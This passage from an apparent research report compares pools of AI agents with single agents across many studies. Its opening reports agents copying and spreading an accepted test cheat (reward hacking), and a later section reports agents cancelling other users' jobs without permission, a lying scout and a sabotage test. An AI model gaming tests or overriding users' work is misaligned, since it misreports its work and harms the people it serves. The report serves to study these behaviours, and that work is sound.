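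Models also differ greatly. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and they reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they could see an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, had a similar result after planting an approved cheat in a code repository. In 200 runs, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either, so the cheat remained for the next agent to find. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that most of the open-weight models it tested almost never copied cheats from other agents' code, but it warns that copying takes ability as well as willingness, so an agent that doesn't copy may simply be unable to.

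These results show that a solo score can miss behaviour that a shared record brings out, but not how often cheating spreads in ordinary projects, where honest work can usually pass the tests. Evaluators could detect this behaviour without a whole pool by adding a planted record to a solo test, as Vaid did in many experiments with a single live agent. It is harder to find out how often a pool would produce the first bad entry by itself. In Vaid's live teams, which had the sentence about acceptance in their instructions, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. In a later experiment with empty records, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated.

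## Combining knowledge held by different agents

In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a teammate's bad idea too readily. A pool can also fail when a good idea never spreads beyond the agent that has it. When one agent knows the fact that should settle a decision, the pool benefits only if that agent makes the decision or convinces whoever does.

### Command passes to whoever knows

One cybernetic answer to this problem comes from the brain. In *The Stability of Biological Systems* (1957), McCulloch described how the reticular formation, a net of nerve cells in the core of the brainstem, commits the body to action. The net receives information from the senses and the rest of the brain. Whichever part of the net first has enough crucial information makes the decision, so command keeps moving from one part to another. McCulloch called this redundancy of potential command, because many parts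 can take charge.

McCulloch and Kilmer later stated the rule briefly in *The Command and Control System of the Vertebrates*: "the requisite information constitutes authority". The system they had in mind chooses between mutually exclusive kinds of behaviour, such as sleeping and running away. In *Warren and the Brain Stem Reticular Core*, Scheibel traces the idea partly to McCulloch's love of the sea and compares it to a naval crew in action, where a lookout who spots a mine should determine the ship's next turn, whatever their rank.

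This was only a proposal about how the brain works. McCulloch and Kilmer wrote that nobody yet had a theory of how the circuit could do what it does, and Scheibel notes that later researchers found far more specialised groups of cells than McCulloch had known about. The proposal is still a useful standard for a pool of agents. To meet it, the agent with the crucial information has to recognise its importance. Whoever is going to act then has to receive the information in time and give it enough weight.

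### When the shared facts are misleading

Social psychologists test whether human groups combine what their members know by using a task called a hidden profile, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Suppose four agents must choose between a north and a south office building, and every fact counts equally. All four know that the north building is cheaper and closer to the station. Only the first agent knows that the south building is bigger, only the second that it is quieter, only the third that it has a longer lease, and only the fourth that it has better heating. Each agent knows two advantages of the north building and one of the south, so each prefers the north. Together they know four advantages of the south building, which makes it the better choice.

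An immediate vote would be 4–0 for the wrong building, and more voters in the same position would not help. Sharing a single fact isn't enough. The agent that reveals it still counts two points to one for the north building, and the other three now count two points each way. Once two agents have shared their facts, the other two prefer the south building, but the two that shared are undecided. All four prefer the south building only after a third agent shares its fact. If the discussion stops as soon as the agents notice that they agree, no agent will share its fact.

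Human groups often fail in this way. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled the results of many such experiments. According to *Consilience* (2026), they found that groups spent much more time on facts that everyone knew than on facts that only one member knew. The groups were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts the method to language models with a set of 65 tasks. A single agent with all the facts can solve each task, but agents with only their own share are seldom right before the discussion. When a group fails, the researchers can therefore attribute the failure to the discussion rather than to the difficulty of the reasoning.

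Anthropic ran hidden-profile tasks in which groups of four agents chose between two options in situations such as hiring or buying property. The agents voted after a discussion, and the group succeeded if at least three picked the better option. In 400 runs per model, groups running on Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models succeeded 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case. Agents voting by coin toss would have succeeded 31% of the time, so these groups did about as well as guessing, or worse.

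Anthropic suggests that groups fail because agents either never mention what only they know or stop pressing it once a consensus has formed. The Mythos 5 groups mostly overcame this. They could find the right option, which their members would rarely have found alone because the shared facts were designed to point to the wrong one. They still scored about 15 percentage points below one agent with all the facts. An evaluator who tested only that fully informed agent would have overestimated every group and seen almost no difference between a model whose groups scored 85% and one whose groups scored 17%.

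### Deferring to an expert

Telling a team of agents which member was the expert did not improve the team's results in an experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026). Teams of four ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and one agent in each team had NASA's reasoning about every item. The researchers measured a ranking's error by adding up how far each item was from its place in NASA's list. The teams' error was 79% larger than the expert's own when they had to work out who the expert was, and 82% larger when the researchers named the expert.

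One possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that agents sought a compromise with the expert instead of deferring. In one conversation, the expert explained that the crew had little need for a heating unit and refused to move it up the list. Another agent called these points valid but proposed ranking it eighth as a compromise. On the moon task, teams did worse the more they compromised and better the more they deferred to the expert. This is only a correlation, and it was not significant on a similar task about a fire on a yacht.

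Compromise also explains why larger teams did worse relative to the expert, since the expert's knowledge has less effect as the team grows. If an expert would rank an item 13th and three others would rank it 5th, the average is 7th. If seven others would rank it 5th, the average is 6th.

Naming the experts seemed to help more when several agents each had part of the answer. In a hidden-profile task about a student election, each agent had decisive facts about one candidate. The teams' error was 66% above the expert baseline when the agents did not know who knew what, and 17% above it when they did. Both figures have wide margins of error.

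All these ranking tasks used small models from 2024. Pappu and colleagues also put stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, into mixed teams and gave them 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They report that teams fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of their "best member", meaning whichever model did best on each question. This standard is close to the score a perfect selector would get by choosing among four models' answers, and no single model reaches it.

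| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

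Strong synergy requires beating the best single model, which the teams never did when they had to find the expert themselves. They came within two points on four benchmarks and were 10.5 points behind on MATH-500. When the researchers named the expert for each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, although with only 100 questions, leads of this size could be due to chance. Teams told who the expert was did make some use of that expertise. On Humanity's Last Exam, naming the expert reduced the shortfall from 41.1% to about 24%. But nobody could name the experts this way in practice, because the researchers had identified them by checking the members' answers.

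One advantage of a reluctance to defer is that it can protect a team from an agent that claims to know something decisive but is wrong or dishonest. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the team's result hardly changed. McCulloch's brainstem did not have this problem, since the parts of one animal have no reason to deceive one another.

In a separate Anthropic test of this problem, an agent had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scouts. The scouts' information partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but it could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. As the rate of lying increased, accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85% with Mythos 5 and fell to 62% with the Sonnet models.

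Anthropic points out that just making agents more trusting would help with hidden profiles but also make them easier to fool, while making them more sceptical would do the reverse. But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can have both abilities. It can do this by judging a claim on its content rather than on how many agents agree with it.

### Two halves of a map

Agents can share everything they know and still misunderstand one another. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents copies of the same six-by-six maze, each with a different half of the squares hidden. The agents had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent received the complete map in one test and both half-maps in another. The second test separates the difficulty of piecing the map together from the difficulty of doing so with a partner.

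Half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze alone when they had the complete map. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two half-maps. Almost all of them did significantly worse when paired with a copy of themselves than alone.

The difficulty was agreeing on what the messages meant. An agent could easily send its whole half-map in one short message, since it consists of only 36 symbols, including those that mark hidden squares. But in one pair running on Grok 3, one agent gave the row first and the other gave the column first. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) read the same either way, so nothing exposed the misunderstanding at the outset.

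OpenAI's o3, which did much better in pairs, began by proposing a coordinate system, stating where the maze started and asking about the squares it could not see. GPT-4.1 mini could also solve mazes alone, but in a pair it began by explaining only what the symbols meant. Having a stronger model write the first few messages before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap, which shows that some of the loss came from a poor start rather than an inability to plan a route. These models are all at least a year old, so newer ones may do better.

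Agents that can communicate do not necessarily do it well. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two programming tasks either to a single agent or to a pair of agents with one task each. The pairs did worse with every model, and letting them talk did not raise their success rate. In a further test, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

### Agents that work for different people

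Combining knowledge is even harder when each agent serves a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user of a shared resource a separate agent, let the agents exchange messages, and compared each team with a single agent that acted for everyone. The single agent did better in all four environments, though the reasons differed between environments.

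In one environment, groups of 4 to 16 people shared a food order or a booking, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Teams of agents met the request about half as often as a single agent did. The request was sent to the agent that completed the order or booking in 94–99% of the runs that ended in one, but it entered that agent's context in time in only 47–67% of them. Agents that had seen the request honoured it far more often than those that had not.

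Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed attempts with different rules. With Opus 5, blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of them, compared with 46% when nothing changed. Allowing only a designated lead to make the purchase rescued 47%, almost no improvement, because success depended on whether the information arrived before the decision.

To get urgent patients seen in time, agents in a simulated clinic with a full calendar had to move routine appointments and rebook the patients who lost them. When the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls, teams running on GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 57% of the time and a single agent 93%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, teams succeeded 93% of the time and a single agent 97%. For this model, most of the gap between teams and a single agent came from the facts being spread across calls.

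Teams running on Opus 5 often had the facts but did not act on them. When the facts were scattered across agents, the teams succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 85% for a single agent. For 80% of the patients they missed, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. For 57%, the agent handling the patient had them all when it last acted. These agents often booked the patient for a later day because they would not displace a routine appointment.

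Better instructions largely solved this. The researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from relatives and other callers, and to book before the call ended. Across all the clinic scenarios, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. But the single agent had not received these instructions and might have improved just as much with them.

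In another environment, agents competed for a limited overnight token budget. Each agent knew how important its own user's jobs were, but none was assigned to compare jobs across users. Teams running on Opus 5 completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, while a single agent reached 64%. As teams running on Sonnet 5 grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. After the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent, but the largest teams still did worse.

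Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models took command without permission, cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs about four to seven times per run. Such runs usually achieved a higher total value. By that measure alone, this looks like successful coordination, though the users whose jobs were cancelled would probably disagree.

### When no single agent can have everything

An agent with every fact, tool and permission in the pool could carry out any plan the pool could, given enough time and room in its context window. Apart from easing those two limits, dividing these resources among several agents can only make the task harder. But the members may be unable to succeed alone, as with the half-maps. A pool can then do much worse than one agent with everything and still easily show strong synergy, because its members start with so little.

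Dividing permissions between agents can produce the same result, even if the agents have no special skill at coordination. Suppose a company lets one agent read customer records but gives it no internet access, and lets another send emails but not read the records. Neither agent can leak a record when tested alone, but the two together can if the first can send messages to the second. An evaluator could discover the danger by giving one agent both permissions, although that test would not show how likely the two agents are to leak a record together.

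The right comparison depends on whether the knowledge has to be divided. A developer who controls all four agents in a hidden-profile task can give one of them all the facts, so every failure of the group results from an unnecessary split. An attacker who controls several agents can do the same if the material fits into one context window. In these cases, the fully informed agent is the right standard, and testing only groups could make the model look less capable than it is.

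Two hospitals that may not exchange patient records have no such option, and neither do two companies whose agents are negotiating over private figures. For them, the fully informed agent is a ceiling that no permitted arrangement may reach. They need to know how much of the distance between the members' scores and that ceiling the pool covers:

share of the gap closed = (pool − best member) / (fully informed agent − best member)

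Suppose the best member alone would choose correctly 10% of the time and a fully informed agent always would. A group that scores 85% closes 83% of the gap between them, and a group that scores 17% closes 8%. To calculate this, an evaluator needs three scores: an agent's score with only its own share of the facts, the same agent's score with all the facts, and the group's score. The usual solo evaluation provides at most one of these.

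## Whether the gain comes from coordination or from a larger budget

A pool may do better than its members only because it uses more computation. Five agents that each read, search and write use several times as many tokens as one agent, and the messages between them add more. Sceptics accept that pools often score higher but doubt that coordination is the reason. They suspect that a single agent with the same budget would do just as well.

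### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a tool in which a lead agent plans a search and sends other agents to look for information in parallel. A pool with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as its helpers scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal test of research tasks. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The pool found the answers by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and did not find them.

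The pool also had a much larger budget. Anthropic estimated that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. A pool therefore uses nearly 4 times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic wrote that such systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

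These figures are often useful to sceptics, but they don't settle whether the gain comes from coordination or from a larger budget. Any agent that used that many tokens might do as well. Or a single agent might not have been able to use them well, because its context window would have filled up with old search results. Anthropic leaned towards the second view, arguing that separate context windows add capacity. Finding out requires testing a single agent with the larger budget.

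### Why one agent should be able to match a pool

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the right answer to a question, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents in a pool write after reading C. Because the messages come from C, they can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

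I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

In this inequality, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality is a standard result called the data processing inequality. It implies that the best possible guess from C is at least as accurate as the best possible guess from M, since an agent with C could write the messages itself and then use them as the pool would. Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about trees of voting agents.

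This argument accounts for information but leaves out the work of extracting it. A large number determines its prime factors, so a message listing them adds no information, but it could save the reader years of computation. Real agents also overlook things in long texts. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this second problem and predict that pools will catch up when a single agent uses its context badly.

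The experiment used questions from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require several facts in sequence. It tested four models, all now old, with a limit on total reasoning tokens. The table shows the average accuracy of a single agent and three kinds of pool. In the first, agents work through a plan in order; in the second, two agents debate; and in the third, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

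| Token limit | Single agent | Steps in order | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent did best on average at every limit shown. (With only 100 tokens, most of the pools were ahead, but no system could reason usefully with so few.) But raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens added less than one percentage point to the single agent's score and almost nine to that of the pool with a judge. At 10,000 tokens, two of the pools scored nearly as well as the single agent.

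The pool and the single agent had the same token limits but did not use the same number of tokens. In a sample of runs on MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much reasoning in a pool as it did alone. That makes the single agent's lead more impressive, but the agent may also have stopped thinking too early. On MuSiQue with a limit of 5,000 tokens, a debate between Gemini 2.5 Pro agents scored 47.0% and a single agent scored 41.9%. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering, it reached 45.5%. Much of the apparent benefit of debate therefore came from getting the model to think for longer.

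Tran and Kiela also damaged the text the agents received. When they replaced 30% of it with random words, the single agent still did better than the pool that worked in steps, but at 70% the pool did better. Adding irrelevant sentences reduced the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it. So a pool can have an advantage when its input is badly corrupted, but such corruption is unusual, and the researchers tested it with only one small model.

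### Six benchmarks with matched budgets

Questions with short answers leave little work to divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with pools on longer tasks that require tools such as web search or code execution. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and a revised version followed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. It covers 260 configurations, each combining a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with a benchmark and one of five arrangements of agents.

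One arrangement was a single agent. In the independent arrangement, three agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised one, an orchestrator directed three agents. In the decentralised one, three agents debated. The hybrid combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents. The table shows average success rates. The worst pools' figures for the first three benchmarks were calculated from rounded percentages.

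| Benchmark | Single agent | Best pool | Worst pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
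| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in *Minecraft*) | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Kim and colleagues report these differences as percentages of the single agent's score. They range from +80.8% for the centralised pool on Finance Agent to −70.0% for the independent pool on PlanCraft, with an average of −0.3% over all benchmarks and pools. Because the results vary so much, the average is nearly useless for deciding whether to use a pool on a given task.

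The two extremes fit the earlier evidence on splitting tasks. To craft an object in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. An orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although all three could already see the inventory and looking up the recipe took one step. In the financial tasks, by contrast, separate agents could study news, company filings and business operations at the same time, and the orchestrator could then combine their findings.

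Even the large gain in finance may come more from extra searching than from coordination. Three agents that never communicated raised the success rate from 35% to about 55%, and adding an orchestrator raised it only to 63%. About 20 of the 28 percentage points therefore required no communication between agents.

Those 20 points might disappear if the single agent could search as much as the pool. Kim and colleagues matched maximum steps and total reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per attempt. But single agents took 7.2 turns on average, independent pools 11.4, centralised pools 27.7 and hybrid pools 44.3. Centralised pools had about the same overall success rate as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which suggests that they used about three times as many tokens in total. If so, the comparison favoured pools, which makes their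 losses stronger evidence against them and their gain in finance weaker evidence for coordination. A budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens is small by current standards, so these results may not apply to agents that work for hours.

Kim and colleagues report that independent pools amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised pools only 4.4 times, because an orchestrator can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of the extra effort caused by failures between agents. The difference in wrong answers was much smaller, since independent pools failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between the pools, error amplification did not significantly predict success. The independent pools also had neither a vote nor a selector, so their poor results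 are little evidence about pools that choose well among separate attempts.

### Does the benefit end at 45%?

The paper's best-known finding is that adding agents tended to make the results worse when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Coordination adds overhead, and a strong agent leaves less room for improvement to offset it.

The threshold comes from a statistical model of all 260 configurations. One term represents the effect of adding agents, and another represents how this effect shrinks as the single agent's score rises. The two cancel out at a score of about 45%. The first term is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the exact figure is unreliable. The second is statistically significant at first (p = 0.004), but not after the researchers allow for the 260 results coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The related finding that pools score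 higher on tasks where single agents also score higher survives this correction, but it is unsurprising and doesn't show that the benefit of adding agents runs out.

A direct check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench gives better evidence. The threshold correctly predicted whether a pool would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%). But each score came from only 20 tasks, so luck could move it by 20 percentage points either way. If luck put a single agent's score above the threshold, a pool would seem to do worse, and if luck put it below, a pool would seem to help. Some of the correct predictions could therefore occur even if the threshold did not exist.

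The rule also has a clear exception. OpenAI's models solved 46.5% of the finance tasks alone, just above the threshold, and 79% with an orchestrator. Three newer models, tested later on BrowseComp-Plus, fit the rule better. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 36% and 34% alone, and each gained 14 percentage points with the best pool. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and gained only 3. In the published version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Someone who has measured a single agent's score and can't afford to test a pool could reasonably start from the rule, but it can't show that a pool would fail at a dangerous task.

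The full statistical model has the same limits. On configurations it had not been fitted to, it explained 37.3% of the variation in success rates (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler model, based on the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0%, so the measurements of how agents coordinated added little. The full model was better at ranking arrangements, and it picked the best of the five in 87% of held-out cases. But for the three newer AI models it chose the hybrid every time, and the hybrid was never the best. These results show only that this set of measurements predicts pool performance poorly, though someone could cite them to argue that pool performance is unpredictable.

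### Fifty web applications

Newer agents can work for much longer than those in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026) tested two recent models on building 50 complete web applications from written specifications. Automated testers clicked through each application and scored it by the share of their tests it passed. Each model worked either alone or as a lead agent that could delegate to up to five other agents at once. Vals AI also varied the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons.

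| Model and effort | Score: alone / team | Cost per application: alone / team | Median minutes: alone / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% / 84.9% | $1.22 / $3.07 | 12.4 / 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, max | 89.0% / 90.4% | $4.82 / $8.54 | 38.4 / 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% / 91.2% | $4.08 / $9.10 | 20.3 / 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 89.8% / 93.2% | $23.77 / $122 | 74.7 / 174.1 |

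Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. The only statistically significant difference in score was the gain of 7.3 percentage points for Sol at medium effort (p = 0.005). Chance is unlikely to explain it, even allowing for the four comparisons. But each setup ran only once, so small differences, such as Opus alone scoring slightly lower at max effort than at medium, may well be noise.

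Vals AI did not test a single Sol agent that cost as much as the medium-effort team, but Sol's two single-agent scores allow a rough estimate. Linear interpolation between them gives about 83.5% for an agent costing $3.07. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, the estimate is about 85%. The team scored 84.9%, so its one significant gain is about what a single agent might have achieved by spending the same money on more reasoning.

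Opus is a different case, because moving its single agent from medium to max effort raised the cost almost sixfold without raising the score. The max-effort team had the highest score in the experiment, but it cost 30 times as much as the medium-effort single agent and scored only 1.7 points higher. Scores above 90% also leave little room for a team to show an advantage, so a harder set of applications would be a better test.

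Most of the extra money went to rereading the same material. Each agent had its own copy of the specification and record of the work so far, and the software resent both to the model at every step. At max effort, Opus's helpers read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for a single agent. A comparison that counted only newly written tokens would leave out this expense.

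The two models also organised their teams differently. Sol's lead divided the application among parallel helpers within minutes. Opus's lead first wrote down how the parts should fit together and then sent out builders and testers in waves, which explains why its teams were slower than a single agent. How much coordination slows a team therefore depends partly on the model and could change with the next release.

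### Elaborate pools against simple votes

A pool can also spend its budget on the wrong kind of coordination. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that design pools automatically, choosing the agents' roles and who sends messages to whom. It compared them with a majority vote over five separate attempts by one model. The vote did as well or better on most benchmarks, often at about a tenth of the cost. With GPT-5 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the vote scored 87.4% for $46, while one automatically designed pool scored 85.2% for $832.

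Jwalapuram and colleagues call a vote over several runs a single-agent system, but this report counts it as a pool because it combines the outputs of those runs. Their results therefore show that elaborate coordination often adds nothing to a simple vote. They do not show that a single attempt beats a pool. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts and a vote raised GPT-5's score from 43.9% to 57.1%.

The researchers found that many of the automatically designed pools were just expensive ways to take a vote. In one system, GPT-5 agents agreed at once in over 90% of cases, so they had nothing to discuss. In another, half of the 14 final designs just repeated one prompt three times and combined the answers. Giving agents expert titles such as "Molecular Chemist" did not help. On GPQA Diamond, a team of generic assistants scored 54.4% and a team of experts scored 53.4%.

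There were exceptions with stronger models. On the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a GPT-5 vote scored 33.9% for $116, and one pool scored 37.6% for $147. The pool answered about six more of the 168 questions correctly for only $31 more.

A pool designed by people did far better. The researchers wrote problems in which several investors trade shares and the task is to find who could first have reached a given profit. GPT-5, answering each problem repeatedly and taking a vote, solved 57.0% of them for $478. The researchers then built a pool in which one agent read the structure of the problem, others found the prices and did the calculations for each investor, and an ordinary program passed the work along and compared the results. This pool solved 96.5% for $555. That is the strongest sign in these experiments that a well-organised pool can beat simple repetition at a similar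 cost. But the improvement may have come more from the procedure than from having several agents. As with the Towers of Hanoi, people worked out the steps in advance, and a single agent that followed the same program one investor at a time might have done as well. With the weaker GPT-4o, the same design gained almost nothing because the model made too many mistakes within the steps.

Debate has a similar record. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2025), Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. Each method did significantly better than a single agent told to think step by step in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Repeated attempts with a vote did better than either, even when debate used a similar number of model calls. With GPT-4o mini on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the single agent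 scored 80.7%, the vote 82.1% and the original debate method 74.7%. Debate did better in mathematics, where the same method beat the vote by about 1.4 points on the MATH problems. All four models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but it is still useful to compare any new method with a vote.

Zhang and colleagues found that drawing each reply at random from several different models improved every debate method. Later evidence on mixing models is less consistent. *MoCo* (2026), a software toolkit for combining models, reports that most of its methods beat a model without collaboration in 61.0% of settings on average. In Kim and colleagues' tests on web research, mixed pools with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than pools of only the stronger model, while mixed pools that debated scored 2.0 points higher. A second model can bring different knowledge,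 but a weaker one can also make the result worse.

### When one agent cannot use the money

The sceptical argument matters less to someone who worries about misuse, since a well-funded attacker doesn't need value for money and can use a pool that succeeds at ten times the cost.

Giving the single agent ten times the budget too, as the sceptic might propose, works only as long as the agent keeps improving. The single agents in Tran and Kiela's experiment had almost stopped improving at 1,000 tokens, and Opus gained nothing from a sixfold increase in spending. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 30% of the time with a million tokens and gets no better if it continues to ten million, because it keeps pursuing the same bad idea. Ten fresh agents with a million tokens each would succeed 97% of the time if their attempts were independent and a reliable selector chose among them.

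One agent that cleared its memory and started again nine times would perform the same computation and reach the same 97%. So the dispute between sceptics and supporters of pools is partly about what a single agent is allowed to do. If its scaffold lets it restart, take notes and choose among its own attempts, it can do what most pools do, only more slowly. If the evaluator gives it one continuous run, a larger budget may not improve its results, and a pool will seem to have a new ability. The fairest comparison for a pool is a single agent that uses the same budget in the best known way.

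Cost per success can also be the wrong measure when two methods succeed on different cases. In Tran and Kiela's closer look at Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent answered 389 of 1,175 questions correctly and the pool 337, but the pool correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. Similarly, in Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, the two methods found comparable numbers per token but largely different vulnerabilities, and a defender needs to know about both sets.

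Most of these experiments also used models that had little or no training in teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that many pools depended on clever prompts and argues that this is unlikely to last. Training could shorten messages and reduce duplicated work, which would improve a pool's results on an equal budget. It could also make single agents better at using large budgets, so it is hard to say whether pools or single agents will gain more.

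### One experiment, four answers

How much the budget matters depends on the question being asked. The results for GPT 6 Sol in Vals AI's experiment support different answers to four reasonable questions.

| Question | Relevant comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does a team do better at the same effort setting? | 84.9% against 77.6% at medium effort | Yes |
| Does it do better for the same money? | 84.9% against an estimated 83.5–85% at $3.07 | No clear difference |
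| Does it do better in about 12 minutes? | 84.9% against 77.6%, with similar median times | Yes |
| Does it reach a higher score if money is no object? | 90.4% against 89.0% at max effort | No clear difference |

A company choosing how to build an application would care most about the second row. A defender racing to repair a fault would care about the third, because the single agent could match the team's score only by thinking for longer. The last row is closest to the concern about well-funded attackers, and here the result supports the sceptics. But it comes from a task on which one agent already scored 89%, and evaluators care most about the dangerous tasks that a single agent still fails.

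## What insect colonies show and where the comparison fails

Ant colonies are the usual example of a group that can do what its members can't. Biologists have tested this by giving the same problem to single ants and to whole colonies. Colonies often do better, but on some problems a single ant beats them. The reasons for both results affect how much we can learn from ants about pools of AI agents.

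### Choosing between two nests or eight

*Temnothorax rugatulus* is a small ant that lives in rock crevices and must find a new home when its nest is destroyed. In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2012) compared how well colonies and isolated ants choose between nests. They offered either two nests, one good and one poor, or eight, four of each. Isolated ants usually chose the good nest when there were two. With eight, they chose a good one only 50% of the time, as Science News reported, which is no better than chance. Colonies chose a good nest 90% of the time in both tests, according to Inside Science.

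Each ant in a colony visited only one or two of the eight nests, and together the ants covered them all, so no ant had to be good at comparing eight. An isolated ant had to visit more of the nests itself, which gave it more information than it could handle. Splitting a pile of contracts too large for one context window evenly among five agents has a similar benefit. But the experiment doesn't show that colonies use their effort more efficiently, because a colony has many scouts and the isolated ant had no help. The researchers also couldn't clear an ant's memory after every two nests, as a scaffold can for an agent.

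Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, later timed how long isolated ants and colonies took to choose when offered either a single nest or a good and a poor one together. With two nests, isolated ants chose the poor one about 16% of the time and colonies about 18%, so the colonies were no more accurate. Isolated ants took longer to choose between two nests than to accept a single one, while colonies were faster with two nests than with one.

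The isolated ants apparently remembered the nests and compared them, which takes time. In a colony, support for each nest builds up separately, and the colony moves to whichever gets enough support first. A second nest tends to speed this up because the colony waits only for the faster of the two. Suppose each nest takes either 60 or 120 minutes to get enough support, with equal probability. One nest alone takes 90 minutes on average, but the faster of two takes 75.

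A poor nest can win such a race only if its support grows unusually quickly. Colonies that chose the poor nest over a good one should therefore have decided faster than colonies that had only a poor nest to choose, and they did. The race model also predicts a slight speedup when colonies choose the good nest, but Sasaki and colleagues found none. A pool of agents that stops as soon as one attempt passes a test gains speed in the same way and has the same weakness, because a bad attempt may pass first.

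Decoys also mislead isolated ants more easily than they mislead colonies. A decoy is worse than one of the other options and should be irrelevant, but it still changes the choice between those options.

### When one ant does better than the colony

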